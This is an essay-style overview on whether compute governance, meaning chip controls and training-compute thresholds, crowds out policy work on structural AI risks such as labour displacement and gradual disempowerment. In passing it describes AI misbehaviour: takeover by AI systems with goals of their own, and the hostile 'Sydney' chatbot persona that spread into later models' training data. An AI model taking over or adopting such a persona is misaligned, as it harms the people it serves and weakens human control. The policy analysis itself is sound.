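# Does the focus on compute governance crowd out work on structural AI risk?

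## Compute governance, structural risk and what crowding out would mean

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or information about it, to achieve the goals of AI policy. "Compute" refers both to the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and to the chips and data centres that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance by restricting exports of advanced chips, subsidising chip factories, and placing extra legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Much of the recent debate over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has been about such measures. The computer scientist Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls compute the most prominent regulatory lever in both enacted law and proposed international agreements.

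Critics argue that rules based on large training runs focus policy on sudden disasters that a single model might cause, and away from slower harms to work, institutions and the distribution of power. Defenders answer that oversight of compute supports the remedies for those slower harms. The dispute is partly about facts, such as where legislators' time and funders' money have gone, but these are hard to interpret until it is clear what compute rules do, what "structural" harm is, and what would count as one kind of work displacing another.

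### Why regulators reach for compute

The standard case for compute governance comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers, several of them then at OpenAI. It starts from the technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute, and the skilled people behind all of them. A government that wants to influence AI needs some control over at least one input, and most of them are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

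Chips are easier to control, for four reasons. They are detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Only around 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, their supply chain is very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and at the time of the report NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. A government that can influence a handful of firms can therefore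 influence most of the world's supply.

From these properties Sastry and colleagues derive three things a government could do better.

- **Visibility** is knowing who is building and running what. Cloud companies could report very large jobs and check the identity of the customers behind them, or an international registry could track each advanced chip from factory to data centre.
- **Allocation** is influencing who gets compute and for what. A government can subsidise computing time for universities, start-ups or poorer countries, or for research on public health and clean energy.
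- **Enforcement** is acting against those who break the rules, for instance by cutting off their cloud access. More speculative ideas include chips that cannot link up in large numbers, and training runs that start only when several parties have signed off cryptographically, on the model of the locks on nuclear weapons.

Most product regulation deals with how people use the product. The report argues for also regulating AI upstream of its use, because rules on use will be necessary but will not prevent the worst cases. A single copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states would ignore the rules anyway. Some harms also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a design for a new pathogen can travel anywhere once somebody has it.

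The argument for compute governance is about severe harms, and critics who say it leans toward catastrophic risks can cite its own advocates. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) call compute controls a blunt tool and say that penalties after the fact are likely to be right for many of the problems AI causes. They would keep controls imposed in advance for cases such as catastrophic or national security risks, where the damage would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. They also think compute measures fit best where the risk comes from a small number of compute-intensive models.

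But it is mainly the restrictive measures that lean this way. Allocation has always had other purposes, and Sastry and colleagues list equitable access to AI as one goal. They also warn that compute governance could itself cause structural harm, because central control over chips gives governments and large companies a resource they could use to entrench themselves. They concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, and that some powerful specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

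### How a compute threshold works

The most common compute rule in AI law is the threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives the total closely enough:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

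Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the six comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. To process one token, the model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, or four more, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

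Training compute can be estimated by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore use 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 60% of the 10^26 threshold that a law firm's guide, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes for California. The developer would have the EU's extra duties but none of California's. Real models also fall between the two thresholds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

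A second method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model rents 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice. The run would take about 106 days, an ordinary length for a frontier training run. A regulator who saw the electricity bill and the rental contract could tell whether the developer's figure was believable.

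The arithmetic is simple, but people can still disagree about what to count. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these only the active parameters count. If our 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its total would drop to 6 × 10^24, which is under both thresholds. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It leaves out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The guidelines allow providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

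The number of models a compute threshold covers depends on where it is set, and that number changes quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

A training compute threshold identifies, before release, models that are likely to be unusually capable, but it doesn't specify what their developers must then do. Erben and colleagues recommend it only for finding the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They add that the link between training compute and ability has weakened as developers get more out of extra computation when models are used. Training compute also doesn't measure how a model is used. Two models with identical training runs have the same total, even if one is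 kept in a laboratory and the other is used to process paperwork for half the insurance industry.

### Structural risk

People have usually classified AI risks by their immediate cause, as either misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, or accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this split leaves out a great deal, because technology also changes the incentives and surroundings in which everybody acts. They called this the structural perspective, and the harm it describes is now known as structural risk.

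They identify a structural risk by imagining one person or organisation behaving differently. If the criminal never gets the tool, the misuse does not happen, and if the engineer is more careful, the accident becomes less likely. With a structural risk, changing any single actor leaves the danger about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the railway timetables of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking schedules that worked exactly as designed forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

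Suppose several thousand firms each employ a dozen people to process invoices and answer routine queries. A lawful, well-tested model can do the work for a tenth of the cost, and within a few years nearly all the firms have bought it. The model makes no serious mistakes and nobody has broken a rule. Yet towns that depended on this office work have lost it, their tax receipts are down, and the clerks who still have jobs are in no position to ask for a raise. A firm that refused to buy the model would keep its dozen clerks and have higher costs than its competitors, but would change almost nothing for everyone else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, summarised "structural" as a case where no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Since there is nobody to fine and the model isn't faulty, the remedy has to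 be institutional, and changes to taxation, labour protection or competition policy might help.

The clerks' case also shows why a training threshold is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. The harm depends on how many employers use the model and for which jobs, whether training it took 10^24 FLOP or 10^27. Measuring compute could still help somewhat, though a labour ministry would probably learn more from payroll records. Most AI computing goes into running models, and wider use generally takes more of it, but Sastry and colleagues caution that the amount of running compute is only loosely related to its effects.

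Structural risks can be sudden and severe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement, monopoly and the erosion of privacy, but their leading example is nuclear. If AI made it possible to track another state's missile submarines, a government with purely defensive aims could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Structural risk also overlaps with other categories. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that jerky braking would make their project look bad to a new chief executive. The crash had first looked like a failure of computer vision. The dispute over compute governance mostly concerns economic and political structural risks, including gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

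That essay argued in 2019, before any law had set a training-compute threshold, that AI policy was already in danger of considering too few problems and too few solutions. It also identified regulators' lack of resources and competence as the usual obstacle to structural measures within a country. Some of the neglect of structural risk is therefore older than the compute rules that critics now blame for it.

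### Three tests of crowding out

Economists speak of crowding out when government borrowing pushes up interest rates and private investment falls as a result. Applied to AI policy, the phrase means that work on one problem causes less work on another than there would otherwise have been. People who say it has happened tend to have one of three different things in mind:

1. The share of effort going to structural risk has fallen.
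2. The level of that effort, in money, staff or laws, has fallen.
3. The level is lower than it would have been without the compute work.

Only the last is strictly crowding out. The other two are easier to measure, so people usually use them as proxies, but they can suggest crowding out where there is none or miss it where it exists.

An invented example makes the difference plain. Let total AI policy effort double from 100 units to 200 while compute governance takes off, and let structural work rise from 40 units to 60. The share of structural work has dropped from 40% to 30%, which a critic can call a decline. Its level has gone up by half, which a defender can call growth. Both have the numbers right, and neither has shown what compute governance did. For that one needs a figure nobody can observe, the amount of structural work in a world where the compute push never took place. Two guesses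 at that world:

| | Total effort | Structural work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After, as it happened | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| After, without the compute push (guess A) | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| After, without the compute push (guess B) | 110 | 50 | 45% |

In guess A, a legislature's staff were about to start a large programme on displaced workers when their chair moved them to a frontier-model bill. Structural work still grew, but by 15 units less than it would have without compute governance. In guess B, nobody had such plans. The frontier-model debate brought AI to ministers' attention, and some of the new money that followed went to the labour ministry, so the compute push added 10 units of structural work. The first two rows are the same in both guesses.

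A fall in the amount of structural work would not by itself show crowding out either, because that work can also shrink when a government turns against regulation altogether. This is a real possibility in the United States, where CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI rules, describes a federal administration that has actively opposed the states' frontier laws. Such a political change would affect compute rules and labour rules together, without either displacing the other.

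Whether compute governance crowds out work on structural risk depends largely on whether total resources can grow. If the total is fixed, any resources that go to compute governance have to come from somewhere else, and a smaller share for structural risk means fewer resources for it. A legislative session has a limited number of days, and an agency with a hiring freeze has a limited number of lawyers. Philanthropic money and public attention can grow more easily, at least for a while. We should therefore expect crowding out in some places and not in others. The best evidence will be specific trade-offs, such as a clause that negotiators gave up to save another, or a post that went to a chip specialist but would otherwise have gone to a labour economist.

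The decline also depends on how work is classified. Cheap public computing for universities is compute governance, but it is also a remedy for the concentration of AI in a few companies. Suppose 20 of the 140 non-structural units in the "after" row were of this kind, and none had existed before. Reclassifying them as structural would erase the decline, because structural work would then make up 80 of the 200 units, the same 40% as before.

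### Two complaints that need separate evidence

Some critics argue that talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, distracts people from harms already under way. Some argue that compute policies in particular are a distraction, because they focus laws and budgets on large training runs. People who hold one view usually hold the other, and often the two appear in the same paragraph. Surveys or experiments on public attention can test the first claim, which is about what people worry about, but the second is about policy instruments and has to be tested with evidence from statutes, bargains, budgets and job descriptions.

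Either could be true without the other. Much compute policy is not motivated by fear of extinction. Heim and colleagues list US and EU chip subsidies, about $50 billion each, and US export controls meant to keep leading-edge AI from China. If such programmes drew money or officials away from labour policy, existential-risk talk would not be the reason. People can also worry about catastrophe and still want more work on structural risks. *What We're Missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these risks are neglected and may themselves lead to catastrophe.

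The complaints overlap most in US state frontier-model bills. CSIS reports that these bills tend to pair a high compute threshold with a definition of catastrophe as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU pairs a lower threshold with a list of risks that includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Legislators can therefore use a compute threshold to address a narrow or a fairly broad set of risks. A critic of a narrow bill has to show that the threshold made it narrow, because its drafters may have wanted a narrow bill from the start.

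## The argument that compute levers steer policy toward the wrong risks

Two groups of critics think AI policy aims at the wrong risks, but they agree on little else. Researchers in AI ethics study bias, surveillance, labour conditions and other harms from systems already in use. They mostly doubt that AI will destroy humanity, and say warnings about it draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Theorists of gradual disempowerment think AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction, but expect it to come through ordinary commercial adoption. The ethics argument depends on attention and money being scarce, whereas the disempowerment argument is about what kind of policy could prevent the harm, so it would hold even if talk of catastrophe had distracted nobody.

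### The distraction argument

In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to warn that AI might soon surpass people and learn to destroy them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, whom Google had pushed out in 2019 partly for organising staff against a Pentagon contract, told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. Hinton had also said on CNN that his own concerns were more "existentially serious" than those of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Whittaker replied, as quoted in Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, that she found it stunning that anyone would say this of harms that are happening now and fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people, among others.

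Whittaker also told MIT Technology Review that the warnings spread because "ghost stories are contagious." Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained in June 2023 that the science-fiction narrative was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on that day. Her point is partly about wasted effort. Even if a danger is real, a regulator who spends a year on it when nobody knows how to reduce it loses time that could have gone to problems with known remedies.

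Other critics ask who benefits from talk of AI doom. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that it encourages nations to race, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Gebru noted that some of the people issuing the warnings were investing heavily in AI companies. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) wrote that the usual rogue-AI scenarios convey fear but don't show paths to realistic policy change. Butterick has his own dispute with the industry, as co-counsel in eight copyright suits over AI training. He also thinks an AI catastrophe is possible, and objects more to how people picture the danger than to the worry itself.

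Critics sometimes mean different things by "present harm". Joy Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* (2023) moves between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence when it criticises the focus on existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) fault her for conflating them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, though they find people who warn of catastrophe similarly imprecise. The difference matters for compute policy because a training compute threshold might catch a large model that helps to select military targets, but structural violence seldom depends on how much compute anyone used.

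The claim about money and influence is the hardest to make precise. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out what each camp holds against the other, while warning that the two camps are stereotypes. The ethics camp holds that people worried about existential risk are better organised, recruit more successfully among students and have placed sympathisers in influential posts, so regulators, academics and funders neglect current harms. The other camp disputes that this imbalance exists. The paper traces much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. One side thinks it is likely enough to plan for, and the other thinks the chance is negligible. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see any money spent on it as wasted, whether or not AI ethics would otherwise have received that money. Calling this spending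 a distraction can therefore mean either that it is wasted or that it displaces other work, and only the second is crowding out.

### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make an academic version of the distraction argument in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that governments discuss, citing the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI as examples. To show what is overlooked, they reviewed 167 papers on the risks of large general-purpose models. They found 64 by following references and citations from a core set they had chosen and 114 through a database search, with 11 found both ways. They sorted the risks into 14 categories and mapped them to effects on individuals, society and the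 natural world.

The review includes only academic papers, as the team acknowledges, so it has no comparable count of what the summit or the G7 process covered. Coding those governments' documents into the same 14 categories would have tested the claim directly. The team also chose the core papers itself and searched only English-language work up to October 2023. The review is good evidence that a large literature on present harms exists, but weaker evidence that governments have ignored it.

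That literature also gives some structural risks little space. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, but fewer focused mainly on lock-in or people's overdependence on AI, which are close to what theorists of gradual disempowerment worry about. A government that had based its whole AI policy on these 167 papers might still have paid little attention to the slow loss of human influence.

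Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also suggest that indirect harms are neglected for a reason unrelated to existential risk. These harms take time to appear and are hard to trace to a cause. A cost-benefit calculation will capture a large harm to a few individuals more easily than a slight but cumulative harm to the planet, even though the latter may affect billions of people. Officials who need a numerical estimate before they act would therefore tend to overlook diffuse harms even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

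### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Most critics made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.) Their version runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
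   - (a) It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - (b) Technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - (d) Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
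3. Therefore it does distract them.

The argument is valid, so it succeeds if its premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether existential-risk talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people both keener to invest and more worried. To defend (a), a critic would need evidence about investors' motives. Even then, some of the money might have paid for work on present harms.

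Technology executives are prominent in the policy debate, but so are the academics, politicians and civil-society figures who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside them. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, while usually playing risks down. They infer that technology executives owe their prominence to existing wealth and power. This is plausible, but existential-risk talk may still have given these executives more influence than they would otherwise have had.

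There is little evidence for or against (c), the claim that companies steer discussion toward the future. The paper offers two anecdotes against it. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, and whistleblowers have complained that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. These anecdotes can't show what companies usually talk about. A count of topics in their public statements and lobbying records would be more informative.

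Premise 1(d) is the closest to compute policy. Swoboda and colleagues respond to it with the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. The Californian example is out of date, because the state has since enacted its frontier law. The veto also doesn't show how much time legislators and their staff had spent on the bill, or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

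Premise 2 assumes that attention and resources are limited. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, citing suggestive evidence that concern about existential risk can also raise interest in other AI risks. Researchers have since tested that claim in experiments on attention. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs could exist. For instance, removing bias and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but useless to someone worried about extinction.

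As written, the argument needs all four effects, so its first premise fails if any one of them is false. A critic could make a weaker claim by dropping (a), (b) and (c), keeping (d), and narrowing premise 2 to legislators' time, which really is limited. Most of the objections would then no longer apply. This narrower argument is the one that matters for compute thresholds, and it needs evidence that legislators wrote bills around future models, that they did so because they worried about existential risk, and that other AI bills lost time as a result.

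### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Swoboda and colleagues take existential risk to mean mainly human extinction caused by accident, misuse or AI systems with goals of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk, including governance work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It presents gradual disempowerment as another route to permanent disaster, which could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot to take over. The paper cites examples of existential risk work but does not count it, so its claim about what motivated most of that work is an informed judgement.

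They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that these systems have always needed people. An economy without workers produces nothing, and a government without soldiers, officials and taxpayers can't do much. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

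Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed close to 60% of output for over a century. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because employers need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to other jobs. If AI can do those other jobs too, income goes to whoever owns the AI, and production shifts towards what those owners want. Firms that keep people in charge of purchasing or investment then lose ground to firms that use AI for those decisions. Employers also don't have to pay AI a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it, and young people who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, which speeds up the shift to AI.

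Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between a relative and an absolute loss of influence. In the relative version, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but make a shrinking proportion of the economy's decisions. In the absolute version, they can no longer afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In one simplified trajectory in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A finance ministry that used wages as its warning sign would see them rise for years before the collapse.

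The argument about culture borrows from theories of cultural evolution. Beliefs and habits have so far needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them or lose out to the beliefs of more successful groups. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to each other could keep such a belief going even if it harmed people. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting now lead models from other companies to behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. People also did much of the spreading, so the case is at most an early hint of the process the paper describes.

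Their argument about the state has more historical support. Governments that needed an educated workforce and a willing army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which has limited what rulers dare to do. Automated forces would weaken that limit.

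Kulveit and colleagues conclude that weakness in one social system will tend to spread to the others, so a state may not be able to repair a failing economy, and voters may not be able to restrain the state. Suppose a cheap model replaces office clerks, and the government supports them with a tax on AI firms. The clerks can no longer threaten to strike, so they rely entirely on the government's goodwill. The government relies on the AI firms' profits, and the firms can spend part of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The payments help the clerks, but they make the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people just as the state has less need of its citizens.

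The strength of this argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from their usefulness. Pensioners complicate it because they supply little labour, yet democracies spend heavily on them and politicians court their votes. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy without depending on workers, so the theory rests on analogies such as the oil states.

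### Why no training run marks the moment of harm

Suppose a country's firms start using AI systems to handle invoices, then hiring two years later, and most investment decisions five years after that. They might use four generations of models from six developers. Each model passes its safety tests and does what its users ask. At some point people have lost control over much of the economy, but no single model caused the loss, and an investigator would find nothing unusual in the training records from the date it happened. If a regulator had blocked the largest model, many firms could have continued with a smaller one.

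*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar view from risk analysis. It describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it must happen downstream, by overseeing how AI enters society and making sure that people's basic needs are met. In its general description, a critical event may trigger a catastrophe after smaller disruptions have worn down society's resilience. That event could be a financial panic or a food shortage, and a law that covered only training runs would give no warning of it.

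A strict cap on training compute could still delay the later stages of gradual disempowerment, because the process needs models that can replace people at more and more tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share, and a cap could interrupt that progress. The thresholds now in law do much less, since they still let developers train larger models. The disempowerment argument is therefore stronger against relying on thresholds than against limiting compute. Even under a cap, however, firms could spread the models they already had.

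### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their suggestions begin with measurement. Statistical agencies could track AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. Researchers could also record how much popular culture people still produce, and how complex legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can follow it.

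Kulveit and colleagues then propose direct limits on AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important sectors. These measures give up some of AI's economic value, so firms will have reason to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind countries whose citizens have less say. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. For the longer term, they want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests, and basic research on how to keep a whole society of people and machines aligned with human wishes.

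This list doesn't include chip controls, training thresholds or pauses in training. The paper mentions compute mainly as the cost of copying an AI worker, and as something an economy might one day build in vast amounts for purposes of no use to people. Its proposals for slowing disempowerment would slow the transfer of decisions and wealth to AI systems, whatever the pace of training. David Krueger, a co-author, has separately supported removing AI chips, so it is possible to agree with the paper's diagnosis and still support compute controls.

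### Resilience as the neglected defence

A third group of researchers focuses less on which risk is worst than on where society puts its defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that many existing approaches to AI risk try to identify harmful capabilities and change how developers build and release them. It recommends increasing society's ability to adapt as well, which it calls resilience. For example, a bank that can detect cloned voices is safer whichever model a fraudster uses.

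In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and said it must become central. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping such models out of the wrong hands can't be the main defence for long. They also think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that the speed of this adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects.

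They criticise AI companies for ignoring those bottlenecks, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. But they are also wary of people who want to protect existing jobs and institutions from change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think slowing down can buy valuable time, but that preserving the status quo should not become an end in itself. In medicine, where clinical trials may hold back new drugs more than discovery does, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

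This puts them at odds with Kulveit and colleagues on remedies. One group might see a law restricting AI participation in markets as a useful stopgap, while the other might see it as an attempt to stop the economy from changing. If legislators abandoned compute thresholds, the critics would not agree on what legislators should do instead.

Kapoor and colleagues give no figures to show that resilience is neglected. Their essay also announces STABL, a new non-profit that will work on resilience. They are well placed to see gaps in the field, but the non-profit gives them a reason to stress those gaps. Resilience work may also lack money for reasons unrelated to compute policy, since it is spread across banks, hospitals, schools and local governments, and no single agency is responsible for it.

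### How far the critics mean compute governance

None of these critics makes compute governance the main target. The table sets out what each objects to and how compute comes into it.

| Critics | Main objection | Treatment of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whittaker and Raji, in their 2023 remarks | Stories of catastrophe take attention from present harms | None |
| Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | Governments favour speculative risks and technical fixes | A resource that a few companies control, and an environmental cost |
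| Kulveit and colleagues | Work on existential risk concentrates on misuse and sudden takeover | A cost of AI labour, with no compute controls among the remedies |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Too much reliance on slowing AI, too little on resilience | No direct criticism, but doubts about slowing capabilities and non-proliferation |

The ethics critics came closest to addressing compute policy in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, a group of researchers objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. These researchers objected to the fears behind the proposed limit on training runs rather than to the limit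 itself, so they might accept a compute rule with other aims, such as making companies disclose their data centres' energy use.

These complaints count against compute thresholds only with a further claim. The ethics critics would need to add that thresholds carry the same bias as the talk of catastrophe. This has some support, because Heim and colleagues themselves would reserve compute controls imposed in advance mainly for catastrophic and national security risks. Kulveit and colleagues would need to add that a rule triggered by training can't detect a harm that comes from adoption. That is a sound reason to think thresholds are insufficient, but not to think they have prevented anyone from passing other laws.

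Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about slowing capabilities and about non-proliferation are the easiest to extend to compute governance. Governments restrict chip exports largely to slow rivals' progress and keep advanced AI from spreading, so the doubts apply almost directly to those controls. They apply less well to the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law, which trigger testing or disclosure requirements but do not stop a model from spreading once it is released.

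## Whether concern about catastrophe reduces attention to other harms

The distraction argument assumes that attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of attention to others. Long before ChatGPT, psychologists and political scientists were studying whether attention to one problem reduces attention to others. Their results depend a good deal on whether they measured how much people worry, what people talk about, or what governments do.

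### Why attention might be limited

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public attention is scarce. Newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", so social problems compete for places, and a problem must stay dramatic to keep its place. Attention in one arena can also prompt attention in another, as when a newspaper story leads to a hearing that becomes another story. On this account, a warning of extinction would hold public attention more easily than a slow decline in office workers' bargaining power, regardless of which deserved more.

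Officials have limited attention too. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out that Congress has plenty of information, because interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply it, but members lack the time to sort through it. If officials gave each sign of trouble a steady weight and adjusted policy to the weighted total, yearly budget changes would roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, as sums of many separate influences tend to do. US federal budget changes from 1947 to 2003 don't fit that curve, because too many are tiny and too many are huge. Jones and Baumgartner argue that this happens because governments' attention shifts, so they leave most policies alone for long periods and then change a few of them a lot. For example, policymakers had information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant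 until photographs of the abuse came out.

This helps explain why a slow harm can go unaddressed for years, but it doesn't show whether another problem displaced it. Displacement is most likely near the end of the legislative process. Congressional committees can work on many issues in parallel, but Congress has to narrow its agenda to make a decision, a step political scientists call the "serial shift". Even then, attention to other issues could rise or fall. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024), the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen asks whether restricting the decision agenda to one set of conflicts might shift attention to other issues.

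Few people who call talk of extinction a distraction have explained how it would distract. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar, 2023) does, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. If so, more attention to extinction means less for something else, but not necessarily for another AI risk. A week of headlines about rogue AI might displace coverage of pensions or road building and leave coverage of algorithmic bias unchanged.

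### Worry and attention in climate research

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate change, using the Covid-19 pandemic as a natural experiment.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. On three of four measures, respondents rated climate change as serious during lockdown as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But people tweeted about climate change much less. The share of sampled UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, while 1.5% mentioned Covid.

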